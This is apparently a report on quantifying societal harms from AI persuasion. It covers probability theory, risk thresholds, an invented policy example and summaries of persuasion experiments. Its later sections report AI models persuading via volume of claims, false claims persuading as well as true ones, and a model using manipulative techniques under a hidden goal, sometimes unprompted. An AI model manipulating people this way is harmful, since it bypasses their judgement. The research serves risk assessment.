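# Deep uncertainty and probability in assessing new harms from AI persuasion

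## The question, the basic terms and an example choice

Risk assessment means working out what an activity could lead to, how likely each outcome is and how much harm it would do. A long record makes this easier. For example, an insurer can price fire cover from the fires of past decades. New technologies have no such record, and analysts disagree about what to do without one. Some still put a probability on each possible outcome. Others think the evidence doesn't support such numbers, and plan without them. Still others work with ranges of probabilities, or measure their ignorance separately.

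There is no record of how persuasion by artificial intelligence (AI) affects a whole society. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found that AI models shifted people's political views more than champion debaters did, and raised more money for charity than professional canvassers. But they call the effects on society hard to predict, because these depend on who gets the most persuasive models, whom they target and what safeguards or other obstacles stand in the way. Influence could pass to rich campaigns, or to the companies that build the models. Small charities could also gain ground on better-funded rivals, and citizens could end up better informed.

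Someone still has to decide what to do with a highly persuasive model. The company that has it can release it freely, restrict it or hold it back, and a regulator can demand any of these. Waiting for better evidence is also a decision, because people keep using the model in the meantime.

### Frequency, credence and ignorance

The word "probability" has two meanings, which people often confuse in disputes about new harms. A frequency is the share of repeated trials in which something happens. A credence is a person's degree of belief in a statement, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. In *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, which grew out of work on nuclear safety and similar problems, Kaplan and Garrick (1981) argued that the two traditional schools of probability were both right and were talking about different things.

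They used frequency to give credence a definite meaning. A credence of 0.632 is defined as the confidence a person has that a blind draw from a basket of well-mixed coupons, numbered 1 to 1,000, will bring up number 632 or lower. Anyone who gives a horse a 0.632 chance of winning tomorrow is claiming that same degree of confidence, even though the race will happen only once. On this view, probability exists for situations where data is scarce, so a shortage of data is no reason to avoid it.

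Both meanings of probability apply to AI persuasion. The share of participants who change sides after talking to a model is a frequency, and more trials would give a more precise estimate of it. We can only assign a credence to the claim that persuasive models will alter a country's politics over the next ten years, because those ten years happen once.

A single number can also hide the difference between randomness and ignorance. Suppose one urn holds 50 red balls and 50 black, and a second holds 100 balls that are either all red or all black, with no evidence favouring either colour. For both urns, a reasonable credence that the first ball drawn will be red is 0.5. For the first urn this number reflects randomness, because even someone who had counted the balls could not predict the colour any better. For the second it reflects ignorance, because anyone who had looked inside would be certain.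 If we draw a red ball from each urn and put both back, the credence that the next ball will be red stays at 0.5 for the first urn but rises to 1 for the second.

Kaplan and Garrick handle this with what they call "probability of frequency". Write φ for the frequency of red in a very long run of draws, and p(φ) for the credence given to each possible value of φ. The credence that the next ball is red is then the average of the possible frequencies:

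P(red) = sum of φ × p(φ) over all values of φ

For the first urn, all the credence is on φ = 0.5. For the second, half is on 0 and half is on 1, which also averages to 0.5. The average doesn't show how the credence is spread, because different spreads can have the same average. The difference between ignorance and randomness matters in practice because evidence can reduce only ignorance. Uncertainty about whether a model's effects last outside an experiment is largely ignorance, since there is a fact of the matter and researchers could learn more about it.

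### Knight and Keynes

Two economists questioned in 1921 how far numerical probability reaches. Knight (1921), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, distinguished three kinds of probability judgment by the way people arrive at them:

- *A priori* probability comes from calculation. A perfect die has six equivalent faces, so the chance of a six is one in six, and throwing the die thousands of times to check would be pointless.
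- Statistical probability comes from counting. Nobody can calculate from first principles the chance that a building will burn, but an insurer can count the fires among similar buildings.
- Estimates have, in Knight's words, "no valid basis of any kind for classifying instances". A manufacturer who considers enlarging a factory cannot find enough situations like this one to count.

Knight drew the distinction to explain profit. A champagne maker loses a nearly constant share of bottles to bursting, so it can include the loss in its price as an ordinary cost. The factory owner cannot do the same for a possible error. Knight proposed calling the measurable kind "risk" and the unmeasurable kind "uncertainty". The modern term "Knightian uncertainty" covers situations in which people can name the possible outcomes but have no sound basis for assigning them probabilities. In *Knightian Uncertainty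 in the Regulatory Context*, the legal scholar Sunstein (2024) argues that such situations are real and that AI may present some of them.

Knight's own text is milder than this later usage suggests. He granted that statistical probabilities and estimates differ only by degree, because nothing is absolutely unique and anyone can form a class of similar cases by loosening the standard of similarity. He also insisted that people in the factory owner's position do judge probabilities, and then judge how far to trust those judgments. A man who knows only that an urn contains red and black balls would treat the chances as equal if he had to bet. But Knight denied that a fraction reached by mere estimation measures anything objective. The forum post *Risk and uncertainty* adds that even a die may be worn or loaded, so no probability is entirely beyond doubt.

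The two halves of the persuasion question lie far apart on this scale. The average effect of one conversation is a statistical matter, because researchers can repeat the conversation with thousands of people. The effect of years of such conversations on a country's politics is close to a pure estimate. Television advertising and social media offer comparisons only under a much looser standard of similarity.

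John Maynard Keynes raised a deeper doubt in the same year. Knight's factory owner at least ends up with a fraction. For Keynes, a probability is a logical relation between a body of evidence and a conclusion, and often that relation has no numerical value. This is a stronger claim than saying that the number exists but is hard to find. As the philosopher Broad (1922) explained in a review, Keynes held that probabilities are measurable only in the comparatively rare cases where the possibilities divide into exhaustive, exclusive and equally probable alternatives. Most situations outside games of chance do not meet that condition.

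Keynes thought that some probabilities cannot even be ranked. If the barometer is high but the clouds are black, rain may be neither more likely than no rain, nor less likely, nor equally likely. He said the same of scientific generalisations when one rests on many experiments and another on fewer but more varied ones, with no common scale for comparing them. Weighing many short experiments on persuasion against a few untidy observations from real campaigns is a comparison of that sort.

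Keynes also discussed a case in which a court had to decide without a proper probability. A woman had reached the last 50 of some 6,000 entrants in a beauty competition with 12 prizes, but lost her chance to compete because the organiser breached their contract. The organiser argued that the value of her chance was incalculable because it depended on the judge's personal taste. The Court of Appeal ruled that a lack of precision did not excuse him from paying. With 12 prizes among 50 women, the average chance was about one in four, and the jury had awarded £100. Keynes commented that the court had reached a figure by leaving out part of the evidence, such as her having come top in her district. The figure was good enough for rough justice, but it was not her actual probability of winning.

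### Deep uncertainty

Knight and Keynes wrote mainly about the reasoning of one person. Public decisions involve many people, who may each be confident and still contradict one another. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, a study from the research institute RAND, gave a definition that takes this in. Deep uncertainty exists where analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, one or more of the following:

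1. which models describe how the main forces at work affect one another;
2. which probability distributions represent the uncertainty about the key quantities in those models;
3. how to value the possible outcomes.

A more recent summary, RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (2025), still includes disagreement but mentions only actions, consequences and probabilities, not values.

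The definition is wider than Knight's because disagreement is enough to meet it, even if every party has a precise number. It also covers ignorance about causes, which probabilities inside a single model cannot express. Lempert and colleagues illustrate this with World3, a computer model from the early 1970s that projected a collapse of the world economy as resources ran out. Economists objected that the model left out prices, which rise as a resource becomes scarce and lead people to use less of it or replace it. The dispute was over which relationships belonged in the model, so better measurements of the quantities already in it would not have settled it.

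Persuasive AI fits all three parts. One analyst may expect rival campaigns to use equally good models and cancel each other out, while another expects small shifts to add up over many conversations. Even if they agreed on a causal story, they could still give it different probabilities. One might also see a large amount of skilled AI advocacy for small charities as a benefit, while the other sees it as mass manipulation.

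### Risk as a list of scenarios

In everyday use "risk" can mean a danger, a probability or a loss. Kaplan and Garrick defined it through three questions. What can go wrong? How likely is it? If it does happen, what are the consequences? Each line of the answer is a triplet made up of a scenario *s*, its probability *p* and its consequence *x*. The risk is the entire list:

R = { (s₁, p₁, x₁), (s₂, p₂, x₂), … , (s_N, p_N, x_N) }

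Critics of an earlier study of reactor safety had complained that no such list is complete, and that the scenarios nobody had thought of were the ones to worry about. Kaplan and Garrick accepted the point and added one more line for all remaining scenarios, with a probability of its own. They also noted that the complaint applies equally to any alternative to building reactors. A fuller version of the definition replaces each single *p* with a spread of credences over possible frequencies, as with the urns.

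Many engineers compress the list into one number. TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*, a textbook chapter, gives the common formula, probability multiplied by consequence. Adding up these products over all scenarios gives the expected cost:

expected cost = p₁x₁ + p₂x₂ + … + p_N x_N

Kaplan and Garrick thought it misleading to call this number the risk. A one-in-a-thousand chance of losing a million pounds has the same expected cost as a certain loss of a thousand pounds, but few households would see the two as equivalent. They accepted the calculation as an aid to decisions but warned that it discards a great deal of information.

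They also rejected the idea that a risk can be acceptable in itself. A sensible person accepts a risk only for the benefits that come with it, and only if no other option offers the same benefits more safely or at little extra cost. Deciding whether to accept the risk of a persuasive model therefore means weighing the harm it might do against what people lose if they cannot use it.

### Two kinds of threshold

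Regulators and companies usually turn such judgments into limits set in advance. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, distinguish two kinds that matter here. A risk threshold limits the likelihood and severity of harm. Under American aviation rules, for instance, the probability of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. A capability threshold is the level of model capability at which safeguards or restrictions begin to apply.

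For persuasion, a capability threshold might take effect once a model moves opinions by more than a set number of percentage points in a standard test conversation. A risk threshold might rule out releasing a model if doing so would raise, by more than a set amount, the chance that a covert campaign swings a national election. Testers can check the capability threshold in a few weeks, but checking the risk threshold requires estimating every step between the conversation and the election result.

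AI companies have mostly chosen the kind they can test. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes "if-then commitments" as a key part of their safety frameworks. Under these commitments, a company responds in a defined way if a model reaches a defined capability. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) points out that this uses capability as a proxy for risk, whereas safety-critical industries look at severity and likelihood directly. Many of the definitions are also loose. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) gives the example of "meaningful uplift" towards a biological weapon, which describes a real concern without quantifying it.

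Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds more principled and capability thresholds more reliable to evaluate, and they recommend combining the two. A company first decides how much risk is too much. It then models the paths from capability to harm, works out at which capability the risk would exceed that limit, and uses this capability as its everyday trigger. Someone still has to make the difficult estimate of how much harm a given degree of persuasiveness would cause, but at an earlier stage, when the trigger is set. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) asks that risk thresholds be specific enough for several evaluators with the same resources to reach the same verdict. This is hard under deep uncertainty, since two evaluators could read the same experiments and arrive at very different probabilities.

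It also matters who sets the limit. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the European Union's code of practice lets AI providers choose how much risk they will accept, but requires them to fix the level in advance so that they cannot adjust it when a release is near. Koessler and colleagues think regulators are ultimately the most legitimate choice to set the limit.

### An invented choice among three policies

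A small example with fictitious numbers allows the rival methods to be compared on equal terms. A regulator faces a model that persuades better than professionals do. The regulator can set no limit, set a staged limit that tightens as evidence comes in from real use, or impose a strict cap on persuasiveness from the start. The losses below combine harm to society with missed benefits, in arbitrary units.

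| Policy | Effects fade outside experiments | Effects add up modestly | Effects spread and persist |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 0 | 20 | 400 |
| Staged limit | 10 | 15 | 100 |
| Strict cap | 60 | 60 | 60 |

With no limit, society keeps every benefit and bears whatever harm follows. The strict cap costs 60 in every scenario because it always prevents the harm completely and gives up the same benefits. The staged limit costs a little even if the worry proves groundless, because it still requires monitoring and early restrictions. In the severe scenario it costs 100, because some of the harm occurs before the restrictions tighten. No limit has the lowest cost in the first scenario, the staged limit in the second and the strict cap in the third.

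The table makes agreement easier by simplifying in two ways. It has no line for scenarios nobody has thought of, and it treats the costs as settled, although the parties might dispute those too under deep uncertainty. The likelihood of each scenario remains open. When a method needs probabilities, the middle scenario has probability 0.2, the severe one has probability *q*, and the mild one has the remaining 0.8 − *q*, so *q* can be anything from 0 to 0.8. Experiments on persuasion do not provide the value of *q*, because they observe individual people and *q* concerns a whole society.

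## How a probabilistic assessment gets from persuasive ability to expected harm

Engineers usually use probabilistic risk assessment to estimate the probability of a disaster that has never happened. They break the disaster into smaller events, estimate how likely each one is, and combine the estimates. The method became prominent in aerospace during the Apollo programme, according to *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025). The landmark study in nuclear power was the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* describes it as the first large-scale use of event trees and fault trees to estimate the probability of a catastrophic failure.

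An event tree starts from an initial event, such as a burst cooling pipe, and branches on whether each safety system works. A fault tree starts from damage to the reactor core and works back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. If a pipe bursts once in 1,000 years of operation and the emergency cooling then fails one time in 100, the probability of core damage by this path is 1 in 100,000 per year. Calculating this requires records of burst pipes and failed pumps, but not of past core damage.

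An assessment of AI persuasion would try to reach *q*, or the size of the harm, in the same way. It has five steps:

1. identify the hazards;
2. trace the causal pathways from each hazard to harm;
3. estimate each step on a pathway from data or expert judgement;
4. carry the uncertainty in those estimates through to the result;
5. compare the result with a risk threshold.

### Finding hazards and pathways

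Wisakanto and colleagues look for hazards by going through four categories: the model's capabilities, its specialist knowledge, the tools and access it has, and the areas of life in which harm could occur. They use these categories because an AI model doesn't divide into components that can be checked for hazards, as a reactor does. For each item, assessors hold everything else fixed and ask what new harm would become possible if that item reached its highest plausible level. They ask the same question about weaknesses in society. For example, if people's shared ways of establishing facts deteriorated, existing models might do far more damage even if their abilities didn't improve.

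The framework also separates harm caused by doing a task badly from harm caused by doing it well. Harm from persuasion is mostly the second kind. A model that changes minds as a campaign intended has not malfunctioned, so tests that look for errors will miss the hazard.

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), of the research organisation SaferAI, take a narrower approach in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, which they developed mainly on AI-assisted cyberattacks. They list possible attackers, targets and types of attack, which gives 560 combinations in their example, and keep a small set that they consider plausible and representative. They concede that this selection favours attacks that were common in the past. For persuasion, one combination might be a foreign government, a national electorate and a network of fake accounts.

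Assessors then trace pathways forwards and backwards, as with event trees and fault trees. Wisakanto and colleagues work backwards from mass manipulation to advanced psychological modelling, and from there to reasoning ability and knowledge of human behaviour. They also list mechanisms that change harm as it spreads through society. For instance, small harms can accumulate, and many institutions can make the same mistake because they rely on similar models.

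Deciding how finely to divide a pathway is hard. Narrow steps are easier to estimate and to match with a test. But Murray and colleagues point out that experts may each picture a different mechanism behind a narrow step, so that the combined figure corresponds to no coherent scenario. A fine division can also leave out routes that an expert would have included implicitly in one broad estimate.

### Estimating the steps

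Murray and colleagues begin with the risk as it would be without AI, using historical rates and case studies. They then ask experts how AI changes each step: if a certain test problem is the hardest that a model can reliably solve, how likely is a criminal group with that model to succeed at this step? The experts' answers for about five levels of difficulty produce a curve from test scores to probabilities, which assessors can reuse when a new model appears. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, also stress that a capability score is one of the inputs to a risk model. Many published assessments stop at the score.

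The panel follows a version of the Delphi method, a procedure for combining expert judgements. Each expert makes estimates alone, discusses them with the others, and then revises them. For every quantity, the experts give a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value and a best guess, and say how confident they are that the true value lies within the range. One risk model can take up to a month of part-time work from people who know both AI and the field in question.

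As a check, the researchers altered three of the twelve probabilities in a cyberattack model, along with the reasons for them, before sending the model to a cybersecurity expert. He objected to all three. This is modest evidence that he could recognise an implausible number, since it comes from one reviewer in a field with plenty of records. It doesn't show whether the other nine probabilities were accurate.

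Because human panels are slow, the SaferAI researchers also prompted a language model to play five cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds, and averaged the answers. The simulated risk estimates rose with the capability of the hypothetical model, as they should, and closely followed those of one of two human groups. Estimates based on two different tests of similar abilities differed by at most 3.6 percentage points. This agreement suggests the method is consistent, but consistent estimates can still be wrong. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) cites an earlier study in which simulated ratings of scenarios correlated only moderately with human ones and had a positive bias.

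*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* also raises a worry about circularity, because the model that makes the estimates has the same design as the systems it assesses. This worry is greater for persuasion than for hacking. The model simulates experts who give written reasons for their estimates, so a highly persuasive model would be writing arguments about how dangerous highly persuasive models are.

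Wisakanto and colleagues use likelihood bands instead of exact probabilities because data are lacking. Assessors assign each scenario a band that spans a factor of ten, such as 1 in 100 to 1 in 10, and one of six severity levels. A table converts these two ratings into a risk level from 0 to 9. If assessors still disagree after comparing their reasons, they use the highest estimate to guard against underestimation. This makes the result deliberately cautious, so using it directly to calculate expected harm would be a mistake, because that calculation needs best estimates.

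The severity scale also contains value judgements. It puts 700 deaths and $7 billion of damage on the same level. One level higher, its examples of "devastating" events include both Brexit and the Iraq War. Many people who voted for Brexit would reject that rating, yet an assessment of persuasion has to rate outcomes such as the result of a vote.

### A chain for persuasion

For a cyberattack, Murray and colleagues multiply the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes in a year, the probability that every step of an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. A chain for persuasion has a similar form:

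harm = people reached × shift per exposure × share that survives outside experiments × persistence × social spread × harm per unit of shift

The shift per exposure is the change in opinion, in percentage points, that a researcher would measure straight after a conversation. The next factor reduces this shift because people in real life are distracted and can walk away. Persistence is the share of the effect that remains at the time that matters, such as polling day. Social spread is above 1 if people pass their new opinion on, and below 1 if friends and family talk them out of it. The last factor converts the change in opinion into harm. Experiments have measured the shift per exposure far better than any of the later factors.

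The ranges below are invented. Each spans a factor of ten, as wide as one of Wisakanto and colleagues' likelihood bands.

| Factor | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| People reached | 1 million | 10 million |
| Shift per exposure | 1 point | 10 points |
| Share that survives outside experiments | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| Persistence | 0.1 | 1 |
| Social spread | 0.5 | 5 |
| Harm per person shifted by one point | £1 | £10 |

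Multiplying all the low values gives £2,500, and multiplying all the high values gives £2.5 billion. The estimates of harm therefore differ by a factor of a million, even though each of the six ranges looks reasonably informative on its own. Harm at the low end would justify almost no spending on the problem, while harm at the high end might justify an expensive policy.

All six factors are unlikely, however, to lie at the same extreme. Monte Carlo simulation accounts for this by drawing a random value for each factor, multiplying the six together and repeating the process thousands of times. If the factors are independent and equal ratios are equally likely, so that a value between 1 and 2 comes up as often as one between 5 and 10, half of the results fall below £2.5 million. Nine in ten lie between about £170,000 and £37 million, which is roughly a two-hundredfold range, compared with the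 millionfold range between the extremes.

The average result, which is the expected cost, is £8.9 million. This is more than three times the median because a few results are very large. An assessor who reports only the most typical outcome therefore leaves out much of the expected cost.

The narrowing also depends on assuming that the six factors are independent. Suppose instead that general trust in AI drives all six. Where trust is high, more people talk to the model, the conversations change their minds more, and the new opinions last longer and spread further. In the extreme case, all six factors are at the same point in their ranges. With the same six ranges, the median harm is still £2.5 million, but the average rises to £181 million, and the probability of harm above £100 million rises from about 1% to about 23%.

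Murray and colleagues partly address this problem by drawing all the values in each run from a single expert's estimates, so that an expert who is pessimistic about one step can also be pessimistic about the others. But they leave out some links they expect to exist, such as the tendency of a higher success rate to attract more attackers. They also warn that their ranges describe uncertainty about average harm and don't include the full variation between individual events. Their method probably underestimates harm when rare, enormous events cause most of it.

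### Comparing the result with a threshold

Koessler and colleagues report that the UK's nuclear industry uses two limits for the risk of death to a member of the public. A risk above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and a risk below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Between these limits, operators must reduce the risk until further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth.

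A regulator might allow at most a 5% chance that AI persuasion causes more than £100 million of harm. The invented model above would pass with a 1% chance if its factors were independent, but fail with a 23% chance if they moved together. The result would depend on an assumption that few people outside the assessment would notice.

Koessler and colleagues propose deriving capability thresholds from risk thresholds, which means working backwards through the chain. The resulting capability threshold is subject to all the uncertainty in that chain. If a regulator will accept harm of £5 million and the other five factors are in the middle of their ranges, the limit is a shift of about 6 points per exposure. With those factors at their lowest, the limit would be 2,000 points, which no model could reach because opinion can't move by more than 100. With the factors at their highest, it would be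 0.02 points, far too small for an ordinary experiment to detect.

Koessler and colleagues say the main objection to their own proposal is that estimates of AI risk are still highly unreliable. There are few past incidents to learn from, the most worrying events are rare, and no one has thought of some of the dangers. Researchers also don't understand well how AI systems work or why they fail. Knowledge is split between companies, which know how people use their models, and governments, which know more about hostile actors and weak points in society. Koessler and colleagues therefore want risk estimates to inform, but not determine, decisions about release and capability thresholds.

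Companies also have an incentive to produce low estimates. As one remedy, Koessler and colleagues suggest having separate assessors estimate separate steps, so that no one can steer the total. In a chain like the one above, however, an assessor who sees only one factor can't say how it varies with the others.

Still, they think that ignoring likelihood altogether can make limits too strict, for example if malicious actors have no access to the model or society has good defences. In 2024 they found that companies mostly asked whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm, and seldom how likely it was to do so.

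In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) tried to derive common thresholds from expected harm. For cyberattacks, they started from an estimate of worldwide damage without AI of about $500 billion a year, with a 90% range from $100 billion to $1 trillion, but they chose most of the other values themselves as illustrations. For biological weapons, they found too little evidence to support any number, and the exercise was mainly useful for identifying what was missing. They did not attempt persuasion, which has no annual loss figure to start from.

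Touzet and colleagues compared nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations, and found that all five combine probability estimates with firm guarantees against the events they regard as unacceptable. Such guarantees are hard to give for current AI models, because their behaviour comes from training rather than from an engineer's design.

### Why a diffuse harm fits an event tree badly

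Murray and colleagues believe that their method also suits harmful manipulation, Google DeepMind's term for misusing a model's power to change beliefs and behaviour in order to cause large-scale harm. They argue that, like a cyberattack, it has an actor, a sequence of steps and a measurable result. They make no such claim for diffuse risks that build up through cascading effects over time, such as labour market disruption.

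Event trees suit some harms from AI persuasion better than others. A covert campaign to swing one election fits fairly well. Someone has to get hold of a capable model, set up accounts, avoid detection, reach undecided voters and move enough of them in a close contest. Any of these steps can fail, and assessors can argue about the probability of each. A gradual loss of trust in public institutions, after years of ordinary conversations between millions of people and AI models, is harder to fit because it needs no attacker and there is no moment at which a safeguard fails. An event tree branches on success or failure, but this harm is the sum of slight effects from many conversations.

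Cybersecurity analysts share a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques, called MITRE ATT&CK. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, harmful manipulation has no equivalent. The choice of steps between persuasive ability and harm is therefore somewhat arbitrary, and two teams could divide the same process differently and have no way to compare their results.

A second difficulty is that the factors in the chain may depend on one another, and this gets worse as a model becomes more detailed. The six factors here form 15 pairs, and ten would form 45. Most current AI risk models assume independence, which *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* describes as rarely justified. A model that assumes independence understates the harm if trust in AI raises every factor at once, and overstates it if a campaign has to turn to less persuadable people as it grows.

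Society also reacts to AI persuasion: rival campaigns may adopt equally good models, platforms may remove accounts, and people may become warier of what a chatbot tells them. A chain estimated before these changes can be badly wrong after them. Modellers can add feedback or simulate large numbers of interacting people, but both approaches need more quantities that nobody has measured. Most current models describe a single period. Murray and colleagues use one year, and Koessler and colleagues suggest that twelve months may suit companies' planning. A slow loss of trust would hardly show up in one year. Koessler and colleagues also mention leaving out second-order effects to keep the task manageable, which would remove social spread from the chain.

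Assessors also cannot easily check whether their estimates were right. Insurers can compare flood models with records of past floods, but the catastrophes that AI risk models describe have not occurred, and the point is to assess the risk before they do. Researchers can test single steps between persuasion and harm, such as how long a change in belief lasts. They can also test how much the result depends on each assumption, but a model whose results change little under different assumptions can still be wrong.

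A chain can still be useful because it shows where people disagree. Two analysts whose estimates of harm differ a thousandfold may find that they agree about reach and immediate effect and differ only on persistence and spread. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* adds that models with very different totals may rank the available measures in the same order. Someone choosing between policies needs the ranking rather than the totals.

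### The expected cost of the three policies

Weighting the losses in the regulator's example by the probabilities of the three scenarios, with *q* for the severe one, gives:

- no limit: 0 × (0.8 − *q*) + 20 × 0.2 + 400*q* = 4 + 400*q*
- staged limit: 10 × (0.8 − *q*) + 15 × 0.2 + 100*q* = 11 + 90*q*
- strict cap: 60

The best policy is the one with the lowest expected cost, which depends on *q*.

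| *q* | No limit | Staged limit | Strict cap | Lowest cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8 | 11.9 | 60 | No limit |
| 5% | 24 | 15.5 | 60 | Staged limit |
| 20% | 84 | 29 | 60 | Staged limit |
| 60% | 244 | 65 | 60 | Strict cap |

If the severe scenario were impossible (*q* = 0), the expected loss would be 7 units higher with the staged limit than with no limit. Each percentage point of *q* reduces that difference by 3.1 units, so the two policies break even at 7 ÷ 3.1, or about 2.3%. The strict cap becomes the best choice only when *q* is above about 54%, because its loss is only 40 units lower than the staged limit's in the severe scenario and 45 or 50 units higher in the others.

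These break-even points show how precise an estimate has to be. An estimate that *q* lies between 5% and 50% is very vague, but it is enough to choose the staged limit, which is best throughout that range. A range of 1% to 5% is much narrower but doesn't settle the choice, because it includes the break-even point at 2.3%. Wisakanto and colleagues' band from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 has the same problem. An estimate in that band rules out the strict cap but leaves the choice between the other two policies open.

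An analyst who is unsure of *q* can still calculate expected cost by averaging over the values it might have. If they give equal credence to a *q* of 0.1% and a *q* of 9.9%, the average is 5%, and minimizing expected cost means choosing the staged limit, just as it would if they were sure of 5%. Their doubt still matters when they decide whether to pay for research, because learning that *q* was 0.1% would change their choice.

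The losses are also open to dispute, and changing them moves the break-even points. If the loss in the severe scenario with no limit were 4,000 instead of 400 and everything else stayed the same, the staged limit would become better than no limit at a *q* of about 0.18%. A tenfold error in the harm per unit of shift could therefore matter as much as a similar error in the probability.

The persuasion chain can supply a value of *q* if the severe scenario stands for harm above £100 million. If the factors are independent, *q* is about 1% and setting no limit is the best policy. If the factors all move together, *q* is about 23% and the staged limit is best, with an expected cost of about 32, compared with 97 for no limit.

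## What has been measured about AI persuasion and what has not

Experimental results can replace some of the invented ranges for the steps between persuasive ability and harm. Most of these results come from experiments in which each participant had a single conversation with one model.

### The shift per conversation

Hackenburg and colleagues ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 text conversations in all. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it with a human or an AI persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The AI persuaders were six models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and were told to rely on information. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

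| Persuader | Shift compared with the control group (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI models | about 13 |

The debaters were in a good position to do well. All had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid research time and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

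In the second experiment, 43 of the debaters came back for eight hours of coaching. They could practise against the AI and look up what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. They improved slightly, but by no more than chance could explain. They matched the AI only when the researchers limited it to human message length and speed. Debaters wrote about 54 words per message and took a minute and a half over each, while the unrestricted AI wrote 294 words in under a second. With the limits in place, the estimated difference in persuasiveness between the AI and the coached debaters was zero, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points either way.

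The AI's advantage therefore seems to come from how much information it can deliver. The AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation without the restriction and about 12 with it. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and people were hardly more likely to think their partner had lied when more of the claims were false.

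The fourth experiment measured behaviour. After a conversation about Save the Children, participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average gift by 21.3 pence compared with the control group, while 18 professional fundraisers raised it by 6.6 pence. Hackenburg and colleagues accept that people may behave differently when more than a pound is at stake.

Other large experiments had similar results. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models on 19,145 people and found the models more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, describes an earlier British experiment in which 19 models moved the opinions of more than 42,000 people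 by an average of about 10 points. A shift of 10 points or slightly more is therefore well established for paid volunteers in a text conversation with an unfamiliar AI.

However, the size of the shift may depend on its direction. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* found that conversations with an AI made people less confident in their political views, but found no sign that they could make people more confident.

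### How often a model manipulates and how well it works

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes changing people's minds with evidence from manipulating them by bypassing their judgement. The study tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, in conversations about public policy, investments and food supplements.

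The researchers gave one version of the model a hidden goal, such as winning support for a policy, and told it to use manipulative techniques. They gave another version the same kind of goal but didn't tell it to manipulate, and they told it not to deceive. A comparison group read one-sided information cards instead.

In the policy conversations, the model used at least one manipulative technique in 30.3% of its replies when told to manipulate and in 8.8% when given only the goal. Both versions changed more minds than the cards did, but they did not differ significantly from each other. Some techniques may have backfired. People who encountered appeals to fear or guilt tended to move less towards the model's position, while those who encountered attacks on other groups tended to move more. These are correlations, and the researchers did not adjust them for the number of comparisons they made.

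An assessor cannot use the rate of manipulation to measure its effect. Nor can an assessor use the number of people who change their minds to measure the rate of manipulation, because good evidence can also change minds.

The results also varied by subject and country, so a single figure for the shift per exposure will not fit every use of a model. The model was most effective on investments and least effective on supplements, but that comparison is harder to interpret because the cards worked unusually well for supplements. Participants in India mostly responded differently from those in the UK and the US.

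### From experiments to ordinary use

Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, point out that most research on AI persuasion forces people to see the message. Outside these studies, a message persuades someone only if they receive it and then accept it. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, accounted for both steps when they compared chatbots with ordinary campaigning. Simon cites their estimate that a chatbot costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional methods. Chatbots can talk to anyone at any hour, but most of the resulting cost advantage disappears once the campaign has to pay for people's attention.

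Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested a slower and less visible kind of influence. They built a general-purpose chatbot and paid 3,160 registered American voters to use it. After four weeks, they randomly divided the users into three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular state payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. The other two groups had an ordinary chatbot, and one of them also had a single openly persuasive conversation on the subject at the end.

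The researchers then treated support for a payment of $1,500 a month as a vote. The open conversation moved this vote by 21 percentage points in the intended direction, while eight weeks of covert argument moved it by 1 point (95% confidence interval −1.6 to 3.7).

The covert chatbot had few chances to persuade. It mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations. The researchers had expected nearly all users to encounter the subject, but only a third had after five weeks. They then added economic news and suggested topics to the chatbot's home screen, but 40% of users still never encountered the subject. The covert chatbot's passages on basic income had a median length of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 for the open chatbot.

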